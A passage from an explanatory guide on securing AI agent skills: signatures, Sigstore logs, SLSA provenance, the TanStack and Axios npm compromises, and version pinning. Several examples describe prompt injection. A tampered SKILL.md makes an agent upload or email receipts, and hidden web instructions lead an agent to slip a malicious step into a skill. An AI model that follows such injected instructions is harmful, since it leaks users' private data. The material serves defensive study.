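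The certificate will have expired long before Tomas installs the skill, but he can still accept the certificate because Rekor's timestamp shows that Mara signed during the ten minutes it was valid. The timestamp also makes a leftover private key useless to someone who finds it the next day, since Rekor would give any new signature a time after the certificate expired.

With Sigstore, an attacker who can log in as a skill's author can sign as that author without stealing a key. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer logged in successfully under that identity at that time, but not that the signer was entitled to use it. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication but cannot check through the login protocol whether the author has turned it on. An attacker who controls the login provider could sign as any of its users, and one who controls Fulcio,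 Sigstore's certificate authority, could sign as anyone.

A login can also belong to an automated job. The haiku.skills documentation includes a workflow for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, that signs every skill in a repository when someone pushes a change to the main branch. The identity in the certificate is then the address of the workflow file together with the branch. Anyone with permission to change that branch can obtain a valid signature without knowing Mara's password, so "the author" is now everyone with that permission. (What such a job can record about how it made the files is a matter for provenance attestations.)

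The example workflow starts only when SKILL.md or a script changes. If Mara corrects only an allowance in `references/rates.md`, the workflow doesn't run and the old signature no longer matches, so Tomas's agent would reject a legitimate correction.

An attacker can also get around the check by deleting the signature. If Tomas has configured Mara's identity and the signature is invalid, haiku.skills rejects the skill. But if `SKILL.sigstore` is missing, haiku.skills loads the skill with `verified=False`. A skill with an edited SKILL.md and no signature will therefore load unless the application refuses unverified skills.

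The hashing rules leave another gap because they exclude hidden files and anything that matches a pattern in a `.gitignore` file, which is itself hidden. Under these rules, an attacker could add `scripts/csv.py` and a `.gitignore` that lists it without changing the hash. This would have the same effect as NVIDIA's option to ignore unsigned files, but without Tomas choosing it.

### A web address as an identity

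The third approach uses no signature. *Domain-Verified Skills (DVS) Protocol* (Zhou, March 2026) proposes that a skill's identity should be the web address from which an agent downloads it. The publisher declares a trust root, which here means the beginning of an address, such as the publisher's domain. A skill counts as verified if its address starts with that text. On a platform such as GitHub, the trust root has to include the publisher's path, because the domain alone would cover every user.

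The proposal relies on HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for web pages, to confirm that Tomas's computer is connected to the right domain and to protect the files in transit. Once downloaded, the skill is an ordinary folder with nothing in it to check, so he can't later show that a copy on Ines's laptop came from Mara's site or detect that malware has edited his own copy. The proposed index of skills doesn't include hashes either, unlike the Cloudflare format that Evil Martians use. The proposal was an informational draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. That version expired on September 3, 2026.

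"Verified" also means less here than it suggests, because the check compares an address with a prefix that the publisher chose. An attacker can register a domain, declare it as his trust root and pass, so Tomas still has to know which domain is Mara's. Without its final slash, a prefix ending in `mara-lind/` would match the impostor's `mara-lind-tools` as well as her account. The draft's examples all have the slash.

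Someone who breaks into Mara's web server, or takes over the account that manages her domain, can immediately replace her skills for everyone or give only Tomas a different version. If the attacker has to obtain a new HTTPS certificate, it will normally appear in a public certificate log, where Mara could notice it, but an intruder on her existing server doesn't need a new certificate.

| Method | What Tomas must know in advance | What a thief can do | How misuse comes to light |
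| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ed25519 key (skillsign) | Mara's public key | With the private key, sign as Mara until users stop accepting it | Someone finds a package that she did not sign |
| Login or workflow (Sigstore) | Her identity, the login provider and Sigstore's trust root | With the account, sign as Mara while he controls it | She finds an unexpected entry in a public log |
| Web address (DVS) | Her domain or path | With the server or domain, replace her skills while he controls it | Someone notices changed files, or a new certificate for her domain |

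For a firm with a few known authors, a local key is simple and depends on no outside service. Sigstore suits public skills better, since their users will never meet the author and misuse leaves a public trace. A web address helps users find the right publisher but should come with a signature.

### What a transparency log can prove

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can extend but not secretly rewrite. Sigstore has two. Fulcio's log contains the certificates it issues, and Rekor's contains the signature, the certificate and the hash of what was signed for each signing. Neither log contains the skill itself, so Mara can see that someone signed something as her, but she has to find the files elsewhere.

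The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which one hash depends on all of them. Take a log with four entries, e1 to e4, where e3 records Mara's signature. With H for SHA-256 and the hash formulas in Stella Ops' *Rekor verification design*, the tree is:

```
h1 = H(00 + e1)   h2 = H(00 + e2)   h3 = H(00 + e3)   h4 = H(00 + e4)
a  = H(01 + h1 + h2)                b  = H(01 + h3 + h4)
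root = H(01 + a + b)
```

Here 00 and 01 are single bytes, and the plus sign joins byte strings. The two bytes distinguish entries from the hashes higher up. Without them, someone could present h3 + h4 as an entry. It would hash to b, giving an apparently valid proof for an entry that nobody had submitted.

To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator sends Tomas just h4 and a. His software hashes e3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get b, and combines a with b to get the root. It then compares the result with a root that the log has signed. The signature is needed because anyone can build a tree around a false entry and supply a matching root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

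A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose it now has eight entries, and a monitor (a program that watches the log) has kept the root of the first four. The new root is the hash of the byte 01 followed by the old root and a hash c that covers entries five to eight. The operator sends c, and the monitor recomputes the new root. If the operator had deleted or changed e3 after the monitor saved the old root, the result would not match the log's new root. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

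A dishonest operator could still keep two separate logs, one for Tomas and one for Mara. Both would be append-only, but Mara's would lack the false entry. To catch this, monitors compare the signed roots they receive. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two roots that no consistency proof can connect, so such a pair is evidence against the operator. The specification also allows independent witnesses to add their own signatures.

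These checks cover the operator's behavior, not whether an entry is true. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs" and compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which catch people in the act only if someone is watching. Only the owner of the identity in a Sigstore entry can tell whether the signature was authorized.

Suppose a thief logs in to Mara's Google account at ten o'clock and signs a version of `travel-claims` that uploads receipts. Fulcio issues a genuine certificate, and both logs accept their entries. Tomas installs the skill at five past ten. Verification succeeds because the certificate names Mara, the signature matches and the logs contain the entries. At eleven, Mara's monitor finds a signature she doesn't recognise. She can recover her account and warn people, but the skill has already uploaded Tomas's receipts. A thief who wants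 users to accept his signature has to leave this trace in the log, because users should reject any certificate that isn't there.

If Mara has no monitor, the entry may go unnoticed for years. Sigstore's *Security model* makes users responsible for watching for certificates in their own names, and Fulcio doesn't do it for them. Searching the log's website isn't fully reliable, since an ordinary log can't prove that it has returned every match. A thorough monitor has to download and check every entry itself.

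Sigstore provides a monitor that runs on GitHub Actions, but according to Sigstore's threat model, the monitor can match identities in only one type of Rekor entry, `hashedrekord`. OMS signatures cover a statement in an envelope, and Rekor has other entry types for envelopes. Mara should therefore sign a test skill and confirm that her monitor reports it.

False entries also stay in the log after Mara recovers her account. A session at KubeCon (2025), a cloud computing conference, addressed this problem. Her identity remains attached to the thief's signature, so users need a separate notice that they should reject it. Delivering such notices is part of revocation.

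NVIDIA's certificate-based signatures don't need an entry in Sigstore's logs, and the verification command in NVIDIA's documentation doesn't check for one. If someone misused NVIDIA's signing key, outsiders would have no log to check for the extra signature.

### Who counts as the author?

The simplest claim of authorship is a line in the frontmatter such as `author: Mara Lind`, which anyone can type. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies self-declared names as one cause of impersonation among agents and proposes a signed credential for each skill an agent advertises. The paper does not report a deployment of this design.

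Signing a package doesn't verify its author line. If the owner of `mara-lind-tools` copies "author: Mara Lind" into his SKILL.md and signs the folder, the signature shows only that he approved the file. An installer that displays that line beside a green tick would make his false claim look verified. It should display the identity from the certificate or the trusted key instead.

A correctly displayed identity can still belong to an impostor with a look-alike name. An impostor can register an email address that differs from Mara's by one letter, or an account name that ends in "tools", and Sigstore will issue a genuine certificate for it. New accounts cost little or nothing. If Tomas has already stored Mara's exact address, his software will reject the impostor's signature. If he instead downloads the package first and judges the signer's name by eye, he may permanently approve the wrong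 person. haiku.skills has a function that reads the signer from a signature file without fully verifying it, so the name it returns could be forged. Tomas needs to get Mara's identity from a source other than the package.

Someone can repackage `travel-claims` without changing it by removing Mara's signature and signing the folder himself. His signature is valid because it shows who vouches for the bytes, not who wrote them. This may be legitimate. For example, a firm's security team might sign outside skills after reviewing them, and Tomas might prefer its signature to Mara's. Similarly, separate product teams maintain the skills in NVIDIA's catalog, but users check every signature against the same NVIDIA root.

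skillsign tries to record this history with a chain that lists everyone who signed a folder, in order. If Mara signs first and the repackager second, Tomas can see both keys. But if the repackager changed a file in between, Mara's signature covers only the earlier version, and her trusted key in the chain doesn't mean that she approved the current one. Someone who wants all the credit can delete the old signature records and start a new chain.

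The timestamp in a Sigstore log doesn't prove who wrote a skill either. An earlier entry by Mara for the same digest shows that she had those exact bytes first. But if the repackager changes even a single space, the digests differ and nothing in the log links the two versions. If Mara never signed her skill, the repackager's entry may be the first.

The hardest case to detect is a transferred account. Suppose Mara stops maintaining her skill and gives her GitHub account to a stranger, who later adds malicious instructions. His signatures have the identity that Tomas trusts, and no one has stolen the account. *Security model and considerations*, from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, recommends watching for a change of publisher. If earlier releases came from one repository and the next comes from another, a user's software can stop and warn him. This check would miss the transfer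 of Mara's account because the publisher's identity stays the same.

The three methods differ most here. If Mara uses a local key and keeps it, her successor has to sign with a new one, which Tomas's software will flag. If she hands over the private key, Tomas won't learn that the signer has changed. If she signs with a work login, her employer can give her address to someone else after she leaves. If she sells her domain or forgets to renew it, whoever buys it becomes the endorser of every skill at that address under Zhou's proposal.

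Account names can also pass to someone else by accident. If Mara renames her account, someone else may be able to register the old name and recreate her repository and workflow. For GitHub workflows, Sigstore's certificates also include GitHub's permanent numeric identifiers for the repository and its owner, which would differ from Mara's. But the identity a user configures in haiku.skills consists only of a name and an issuer.

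### How many skills carry a signature?

There seems to be no count of signed skills across the main registries. The only available figure for a catalog is NVIDIA's. The catalog's README gives 110 verified skills across 24 products in one place, but its product table adds up to 130 skills across 26. Either number is about 0.01% of the 1 million published skills that Anthropic reports.

The README also states that NVIDIA's publishing process drops any skill without a signature file, which supports the claim that every skill in the catalog has one. The README doesn't mention verifying the signatures at that stage, so this doesn't establish that they are all valid.

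ClawHub's May 2026 record for the signing tool skillsign shows 2,504 downloads, 94 installations since January and 3 current installations. These figures count copies of the tool rather than signed skills, and one person could use it to sign hundreds of skills or none. Signed skills are also hard to count from Sigstore's logs, because a hash and a certificate don't show whether the signed object was a skill or other software.

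## Provenance attestations: records of how a skill was made

An attestation is a signed statement about one exact set of files. Attestations can show where the files in `travel-claims` came from and what anyone did with them before Mara signed, which her signature doesn't show.

### The parts of an attestation

The usual format is the in-toto statement, which NVIDIA's signature files also use. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. `_type` identifies the format, `subject` lists the files or packages with their digests, `predicateType` gives the kind of claim, and `predicate` holds the claim itself. According to JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, the envelope around the statement holds one or more signatures, each with a key identifier.

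An invented and simplified attestation for `travel-claims` could look like this, with T for the folder's git tree identifier and C for a commit:

```
statement
  _type:          in-toto Statement, version 1
  subject:        travel-claims, gitTree T
  predicateType:  build record
  predicate:
    builder:      GitHub Actions, on GitHub's own machines
    repository:   mara-lind/skills
    workflow:     release.yml on the main branch
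    commit:       C
signature:        by the build service, over the whole statement
```

Tomas's software first checks the signature against a key that he accepts for build records. It then computes the tree identifier of the folder he received and compares it with T. If it skipped this step, an attacker could attach Mara's genuine attestation to a different folder. Finally, the software compares the repository, workflow and branch with the ones Tomas expects. An attacker can easily get a valid attestation for a folder from his own repository, so a program that accepts any valid attestation offers little protection.

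Tomas can also trust different signers for different claims. He may accept Ines's signature on a review but not on a build record, because she doesn't run the build service.

An attestation's subject can be a skill folder as well as a single file, because in-toto has added git commits and git trees to its standard's list of digest types, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. The signers still have to agree on a digest type, because nobody can directly compare a tree identifier in the build record with an archive digest in Ines's review.

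### What the SLSA build levels require

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software between its source code and its users. Its Build Track grades how far a user can rely on a build record. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | What the build platform must do | What users gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
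| L1 | Automatically record who built the package, by what process and from what main input | Protection from mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit, but anyone can easily forge the record |
| L2 | Run as a hosted service and sign the record itself | Detection of changes made after the build |
| L3 | Also keep builds from influencing one another, and keep signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Protection from most tampering during the build |

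At L1, a script on Mara's laptop could write the record, and malware on the laptop could write a false one. At L2, someone who replaces `total.py` at the registry can't get the build service to sign a record for the altered folder. But they may still get one signed if they can run their own code during the build, which L3 is meant to prevent.

According to SLSA (2026), users at L2 have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at L3 they trust the platform instead. On GitHub, developers can currently reach L3 only by calling a shared workflow rather than writing their own, so users then depend on whoever controls the shared workflow.

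Even at L3, the record covers only how the platform turned source files into a package. A package's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, and the SLSA specification doesn't cover producers who intentionally publish malicious software.

### When the build is only a copy

Build provenance is most valuable for compiled software, because users can't easily tell which source code a compiled program came from. SLSA's specification gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose published version didn't match its supposed source. Build provenance would have identified the real source.

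For a skill like `travel-claims`, the "build" only copies text files from a repository. Tomas can download the folder at commit C and compare it with the one from the registry, and every byte should match. He doesn't need an attestation for this, and a compromised build service can't affect the comparison. For compiled software, SLSA suggests that independent parties rebuild a package and compare the results. This works only if the same source always produces the same output, as it does when the build only copies text files.

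A build record still has some uses. It identifies the commit Tomas needs to compare the published folder with. If Mara's repository is private or deleted, he can't make the comparison, and the signed record may be his only evidence of the source. Some skills also have a real build step. Mara's release job might generate `claim.xlsx` from a template or bundle a Python library with `total.py`. The published folder then won't match the repository, and Tomas can use the build record to account for the difference.

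A registry may therefore offer provenance for plugins, which extend the agent program and often contain built code, but not for skills. A plugin's provenance label is not evidence about a skill from the same publisher. On a registry such as ClawHub, Tomas should look for an attestation whose subject is the skill he is downloading. If the skill comes inside a plugin, the plugin's attestation may cover only the archive as a whole, not the skill folder on its own.

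### Commits, reviews, scans and sessions

Other claims about a skill remain informative even if nobody compiles anything. Two more invented statements about the same folder show what they could contain:

```
review   subject:  gitTree T       signer: Ines
         read:     every file; compared rates.md with the 2026 allowances
         skipped:  formulas in claim.xlsx

scan     subject:  gitTree T       signer: the registry
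         scanner:  ExampleScan 3.2, rules of November 1, 2026
         skipped:  assets/
         result:   no findings
```

Ines's statement is more useful than the word "approved" because Tomas can see what she didn't check. If he is worried about the spreadsheet, he knows he still has to look at it. She could also have missed something in the files she did read. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) goes further and proposes whole repositories in which reviewers certify each component, and both people and AI agents build software only from certified ones. Such a repository would save Tomas from finding a reviewer, but he would depend on its standards.

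A scan result should record the scanner's version because newer rules may catch what older ones missed. The statement that version 3.2 found nothing remains true even if version 3.3 later finds a hidden instruction in the same folder. The result should also record which files were scanned. For example, NVIDIA runs its evaluation program on the complete skill folder, but the security scan within that program leaves out the evaluation files and some others.

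A commit identifier doesn't show how the changes got into the repository. SLSA added a Source Track in version 1.2 to record this, including whether the repository enforced its review rules and who took part. A draft of the next SLSA specification clarifies that the repository's owner alone decides the expected process. If Mara works alone and her rules let her approve her own changes, an attestation can truthfully record that she followed the rules. Tomas would have to read those rules to learn that no second person had looked at the skill.

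AI agents now write some of the text too. Suppose Mara's agent drafted `travel-claims` after reading a web page with hidden instructions, and added the fifth step without her noticing. The commit would carry her name and look like any other. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, would attach a signed in-toto statement to each such commit. The statement identifies the agent software and its version, the person accountable for the work, and the start and end times. It can also list the models, tools, reference documents and reviewers, and include digests of the session logs.

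Such a record would help most after an incident. If Mara learned that one of her agent's tools had been feeding it malicious instructions, she could find every skill made in a session that used the tool. She wouldn't have to publish the logs, which might contain clients' receipts, because the digests would let her show selected logs later and prove she hadn't changed them.

The proposal makes the lists of models and reviewers optional, so a valid record could omit both. Kainan and Hershman caution that a signature doesn't show that a record is complete or that its claims are true. They don't report the system being in operation.

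Few users will want to evaluate four kinds of attestation before installing a skill that fills in expense claims. SLSA addresses this with a verification summary attestation. A verifier that Tomas trusts, such as his firm's security team, checks the separate attestations against its own policy and signs one summary. His installer then has to check only the summary, but the security team decides what evidence is good enough.

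### Does NVIDIA's signature cover the skill card?

NVIDIA's skill card covers a skill's owner, licence, known risks, intended use, deployment regions, output and references. Unlike an in-toto statement, it isn't required to include a digest, so the card alone doesn't identify an exact version of the skill.

The signature covers the card only if the card is in the signed folder. NVIDIA's procedure calls for a file named `skill-card.md`, but a release may "ship or link to" it. If a skill only links to its card, the signature covers the link and not the page it leads to. Tomas can check this by looking for the card in the signature's list of files. He shouldn't use the option to ignore unsigned files when checking, because someone could then add a reassuring card to a signed skill that had none.

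NVIDIA has to sign the folder again to add a newly discovered risk to a card inside it. It can update a linked card immediately, but anyone who takes over the page can delete a warning. A linked scan report, which NVIDIA also accepts, has the same problem. A publisher could put the linked document's digest in the signed folder, so users would at least notice a change.

NVIDIA also asks for a file named `BENCHMARK.md`, with results from test tasks that agents performed with and without the skill. If this file is in the folder, the signature shows that NVIDIA released the skill with those results, but someone would have to repeat the tests to check them.

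### The TanStack compromise

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for web applications, distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious versions carried valid provenance from TanStack's own repository and release workflow, although the attacker hadn't stolen an npm token or changed the workflow. Tanner Linsley of TanStack described the attack the same day in an account that traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces in full.

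The attacker started on May 10 by making a fork, or personal copy, of TanStack's router repository and giving it a different name, which kept it out of searches. The attacker then added a commit to the fork with about 30,000 lines of JavaScript, under the author name "claude" and an invented email address. The next morning, the attacker opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the original repository.

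One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the code in each pull request to measure how it would affect the size of TanStack's packages. The job used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so it started without a maintainer's approval and shared a cache with TanStack's release job. A cache stores downloaded files so that later jobs can reuse them. The workflow's author had tried to contain untrusted code by giving the job read-only permissions, but those permissions don't prevent a job from saving to the cache. The attacker's code saved a poisoned 1.1 GB cache entry under the name that the release job would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the cache entry remained.

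Nearly eight hours after that, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's programs along with TanStack's build and tests. It also had permission to request a short-lived login token for npm. The attacker's programs extracted this token from the memory of the process running the job and published directly to npm. The tests failed, so the job skipped its own publishing step, but by then the malicious packages were on npm. A second merge started another run, which published a second malicious version of each package before it failed too.

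When someone installed one of these versions, a script of about 2.3 MB collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys from their computer. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath, according to SLSA.

The attestations correctly identified GitHub's hosted service as the builder, `TanStack/router` as the repository and `release.yml` on the main branch as the workflow. But a build platform can record only what it observes, and it could not detect that some of the code running in that workflow came from a stranger. Even a user who required the right repository and workflow would have accepted the packages.

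Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity, the security company that detected the attack, described the provenance as valid at SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent one build from poisoning another's cache and must keep the signing identity away from the build's steps, and this attack depended on the absence of both protections. The signatures were valid, but a valid signature doesn't show which level the build platform meets. Level 3 also wouldn't have fixed the dangerous trigger, which is outside SLSA's scope and can expose a project to other attacks.

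Two checks outside the attestations could have exposed the malicious packages. One is an alert for packages published by failed runs. Both release runs had failed, and SLSA notes that such an alert would have caught this within minutes. The other is a comparison with a clean rebuild from the main branch. The packages contained a large file, `router_init.js`, which the rebuild would have lacked because, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker needed no write access to TanStack's repository.

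TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. Linsley considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### The Axios compromise

Six weeks earlier, an attacker had published malicious versions of Axios without valid provenance. Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with over 100 million weekly downloads according to Datadog Security Labs. The malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, were published on March 31, 2026, with a new dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. npm removed the packages about three hours later.

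The attacker had spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer, whose account appears in *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The attacker posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with staff profiles that he believes were fake. During a video meeting, he saw a notice that something on his system was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker access to his computer and npm account. When users reported the malicious versions on GitHub, the attacker used the compromised account to delete their reports.

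The evidence indicates that missing provenance was a usable warning, at least for version 1.14.1. According to Datadog Security Labs, the project had published the legitimate version 1.14.0 from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, in which an automated job logs in to npm with a short-lived token. The attacker published directly from the maintainer's account. VentureBeat reports that the malicious versions had no provenance and that npm has no rule to reject a version without provenance from a project that previously included it.

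One early account is hard to reconcile with this. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) wrote in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* that Axios still had an open request to adopt trusted publishing. A possible explanation, from VentureBeat's account, is that an older long-lived token still worked alongside the new method. Datadog's comparison covers only 1.14.0, so it doesn't establish that earlier releases in the 0.30 series had provenance.

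The first infections occurred 89 seconds after publication, according to VentureBeat, so a warning that a person has to notice would have come too late for many users. Software with a record that 1.14.0 came from the release workflow could have automatically blocked 1.14.1, which did not. Willison suggests another simple check, which is to look for a matching release on GitHub. Neither malicious version had one.

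A different attacker with the same control of a maintainer's computer might have avoided this warning by pushing a commit and starting the official release job, which would then have produced valid provenance for malicious code. *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) described this limit of trusted publishing on May 2, after the Axios attack. Nine days later, the TanStack attacker obtained valid provenance without controlling a maintainer's account.

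### Checking a new release of a skill

Missing provenance is a warning sign when a skill's earlier releases had it. Otherwise it usually isn't, because most authors have never provided any. If every version of `travel-claims` up to 1.2 came with an attestation from Mara's release workflow, and 1.3 arrives without one, Tomas's installer should stop and prompt him to contact her. The installer therefore has to record what provenance earlier releases had. The cause may be innocent, such as a broken workflow, but Tomas loses little by waiting.

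Even if 1.3 has a valid attestation, the installer should compare the skill with the commit the attestation names. This is easier for skills than for TanStack's packages because nobody has to repeat a complicated build, so a simple comparison shows any added file or sentence. The comparison wouldn't have helped if someone had put the malicious text in Mara's repository first.

The installer also has to check that the commit is on a branch Mara controls, because GitHub serves commits from a repository's forks under the original repository's address, as OSV explains. The TanStack malware used a dependency whose address began with `github:tanstack/router`, followed by a commit identifier, but the commit was in a fork. A stranger could likewise fork Mara's repository, add a fifth step to the skill and give Tomas a working address that begins with `mara-lind/skills`, even though Mara had never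 accepted the change.

The TanStack attack used the forged author name "claude", so claims that a particular model wrote a skill deserve similar caution. A commit's author line is no more reliable than the one in SKILL.md and can't replace a signed record of the session.

Mara can make her release job much safer than TanStack's because releasing a text skill only requires fetching the files at one commit and signing them. The job doesn't have to install packages, restore a cache or run any code from the repository. She can run the tests for `total.py` in a separate job that has no permission to sign, and have the release job take its files directly from the commit rather than from the test job. Malicious code in the tests would then have no signing token to steal.

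She could also require a person to approve each release. npm introduced such a step, called staged publishing, in May 2026, according to getcommit.dev, a company blog. The automated job uploads a new version, but users don't receive it by default until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. With staged publishing, the TanStack attacker would have needed more than the token to release the packages.

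But the approver has to read the changes. TanStack's malware was a large, obfuscated program that broke the tests, while an attack on a skill may need only one extra sentence in SKILL.md. If that sentence told the agent to email the receipts somewhere, the tests of `total.py` would still pass, and an approver who looked only at the test results would release the altered skill.

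## Pinning versions, taking updates and withdrawing bad releases

Someone who approves a release can miss a bad sentence in it, so Tomas may not want every new version of `travel-claims` as soon as it appears. He can pin the skill so that his installer accepts only the release he names. But pinning can mean naming a version, a tag, a commit or a digest, and the choice affects who can still change the files he gets.

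### Four things called a pin

A version name such as 1.2 is only a label, and the registry sends whatever files it has stored under that label. If the registry allows authors to replace a release, Mara can send Tomas different files tomorrow under the same number. Anyone who controls her account or the registry can do the same.

A git tag is a label that points to a commit. Mara might give version 1.2 the tag `v1.2.0`. Unless she has protected it, anyone who can write to her repository can delete the tag and create it again on another commit. Some authors move tags on purpose, keeping `v1` on the newest compatible release so that users who ask for `v1` receive fixes without changing anything.

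Git computes a commit identifier from the commit's contents, so nobody can put different files under the same identifier without a SHA-1 collision. This helps only if the software fetching the files recomputes the identifier. Git does so when it copies a repository, but an installer that downloads individual files over the web may rely on GitHub to send the right ones.

Pinning a digest of the folder or archive works with or without git, and wherever the files come from, as long as Tomas's installer computes the digest and stops if it doesn't match the pinned one.

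| Pin | Example | Who can still change what Tomas receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version name | `1.2` | Mara, the registry, or whoever takes over her account or the skill's name |
| Tag | `v1.2.0` | Anyone who can write to the repository, unless the tag is locked |
| Commit | all 40 characters of the identifier | Nobody, if the installer checks the files against it and SHA-1 holds |
| Digest | SHA-256 of the folder or archive | Nobody, if the installer checks it |

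Even with the last two, Tomas's next installation will fail if Mara deletes her repository. A firm that depends on a skill should keep its own copy of the pinned files.

### What `gh skill` installs

If Tomas doesn't give a version, `gh skill install` takes the latest tagged release in the repository. If there isn't one, it takes the newest commit on the default branch. Two colleagues who run the same command a week apart can therefore get different versions of the skill. To pin a version, Tomas adds `@v1.2.0` to the skill's name or uses the `--pin` option, with either a tag or a commit. `gh skill update` then skips that skill. It checks all the others for changes, and with `--all` it updates them without asking.

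GitHub describes the pinned value as "a git tag or commit SHA" but doesn't specify which the command tries first. One of GitHub's examples pins the shortened identifier `abc123def`. Someone with write access to Mara's repository could create a tag with that name, and the command might follow the tag instead of the commit. Nine hexadecimal characters also allow only 2^36 values, about 69 billion, so an attacker could keep generating commits until one started with the same nine characters. Tomas avoids both problems by using all 40 characters of the commit SHA.

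Each tag also belongs to a single repository. If a stranger republishes `travel-claims` with his own `v1.2.0`, that tag has no connection to Mara's. The `--upstream` option installs a republished skill from its original source, so Tomas needs to know which repository his tag refers to.

### Are users who pin a tag "fully protected"?

When it introduced the command, GitHub recommended that publishers turn on immutable releases. It said that with this setting on, "even if someone gets control of your repository they cannot change existing releases", and users who pin tags are "fully protected".

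GitHub's immutable releases became generally available in October 2025. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases*, publishing one locks its tag to a specific commit. While the release exists, nobody can move or delete the tag or change the attached files. The owner can delete the release and then the tag, but can't reuse the tag name. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) explains that GitHub also creates a signed attestation for each immutable release, which users can check outside GitHub.

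Suppose Tomas has pinned `v1.2.0`, which Mara published as an immutable release, and an attacker later takes over Mara's GitHub account. The attacker can't change the files that tag delivers, so GitHub's claim is right for Tomas.

The `v1.2.0` tag stays movable if Mara turned the setting on only after she published 1.2, because GitHub's *Preventing changes to your releases* warns that the setting applies only to future releases. The tag also stays movable if it has no release attached. GitHub recommends such bare tags to authors of reusable automation steps who want to keep a tag movable. Tomas types the same command for a locked tag and a movable one, and the documentation of `gh skill install` doesn't mention any check for the difference.

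The protection also covers only existing releases. On Saturday, Tomas's colleague installs `travel-claims` without naming a version and gets `v1.2.1`, which the attacker published that morning. Another colleague pins it. The attacker's release is immutable too, so when Mara recovers her account, she can't correct the malicious files under that tag. She can only delete the release and publish a new one. The attacker could also have deleted `v1.2.0`, which would have left Tomas unable to reinstall it.

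"Fully protected" therefore refers only to the case where a good release was immutable from the day it came out and the user pinned its tag. Pinning the full commit gives Tomas the same protection without depending on Mara's settings. Neither pin covers later edits on his disk or anything the skill fetches from the internet while it runs.

### The digest in the discovery index

Cloudflare's *Agent Skills Discovery via Well-Known URIs* (2026) is the draft behind Evil Martians' index of skills. In version 0.2.0, every entry has a digest that installers must check, so the system looks at first like digest pinning.

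A publisher can change a skill's digest in the index at any time, and a client that finds a new digest treats the skill as updated and downloads the new file. Evil Martians rebuild their archives and index together, so a change in a skill's repository goes out with a correct digest at the next deployment. They chose this because if the index pointed to an address that follows a branch, the next change to the branch would make the digest wrong, and every conforming installer would refuse the skill until someone updated the index.

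What a matching digest proves depends on who supplies the digest and who supplies the file. The draft allows the file and the index, which lists the digest, to be on different servers. If Mara keeps the index on her own domain and the archive with a hosting company, an attacker at the hosting company can't replace the archive undetected, because the replacement's digest wouldn't match the one on her domain.

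If one server supplies both the archive and the index, an attacker who controls it can replace both, and Tomas's installer will accept the malicious skill. A matching hash then shows only that the archive belongs to the index he just downloaded. The check still catches a damaged download or an old cached archive that doesn't match a new index. The draft also recommends a list of trusted domains, which would block a stranger's site but wouldn't protect Tomas from an intruder on Mara's site.

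Tomas can pin the skill by saving its digest when he first approves it and having his installer reject any other digest until he approves the new one. The draft also has clients save digests, but only to check whether they need to download a file again.

The digest also helps only users whose installer checks it. Evil Martians offer four ways to install their skills, and they say only Vercel's `skills` tool checks the digest before writing anything to disk. `gh skill` reads the skill's repository directly, Claude Code's plugin command uses a marketplace, and a plain `curl` download checks nothing.

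### What lockfiles record

A lockfile helps a team install the same skills on every computer. After one developer installs a skill and saves the lockfile with the project, another can run one command and should get the same skill. For this to work, the lockfile needs to record where the skill came from, which commit to fetch and the expected digest.

Vercel's `skills` tool records less than this. As of April 2026, according to Skills CLI's *Lock files*, it keeps one lockfile for the user and one for each project. The user's lockfile records the repository, the skill's path, the installation time and the folder's git tree identifier. The project's lockfile, `skills-lock.json`, records only the source, the source type and a SHA-256 hash of the folder. Neither example in *Lock files* includes a commit.

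Suppose Mara changes the skill on Wednesday and Tomas restores it from `skills-lock.json` on Thursday. The lockfile records the repository and the hash of Monday's folder, but not the commit. The tool can fetch the current files and detect that they don't match, but it can't look up which commit to fetch instead. Skills CLI's *CLI options* compares the restoring command, `experimental_install`, to `npm install` and recommends it for keeping a team's skills consistent. The description doesn't mention checking the hash. Without that check, Tomas would get Wednesday's skill while the lockfile still showed Monday's hash.

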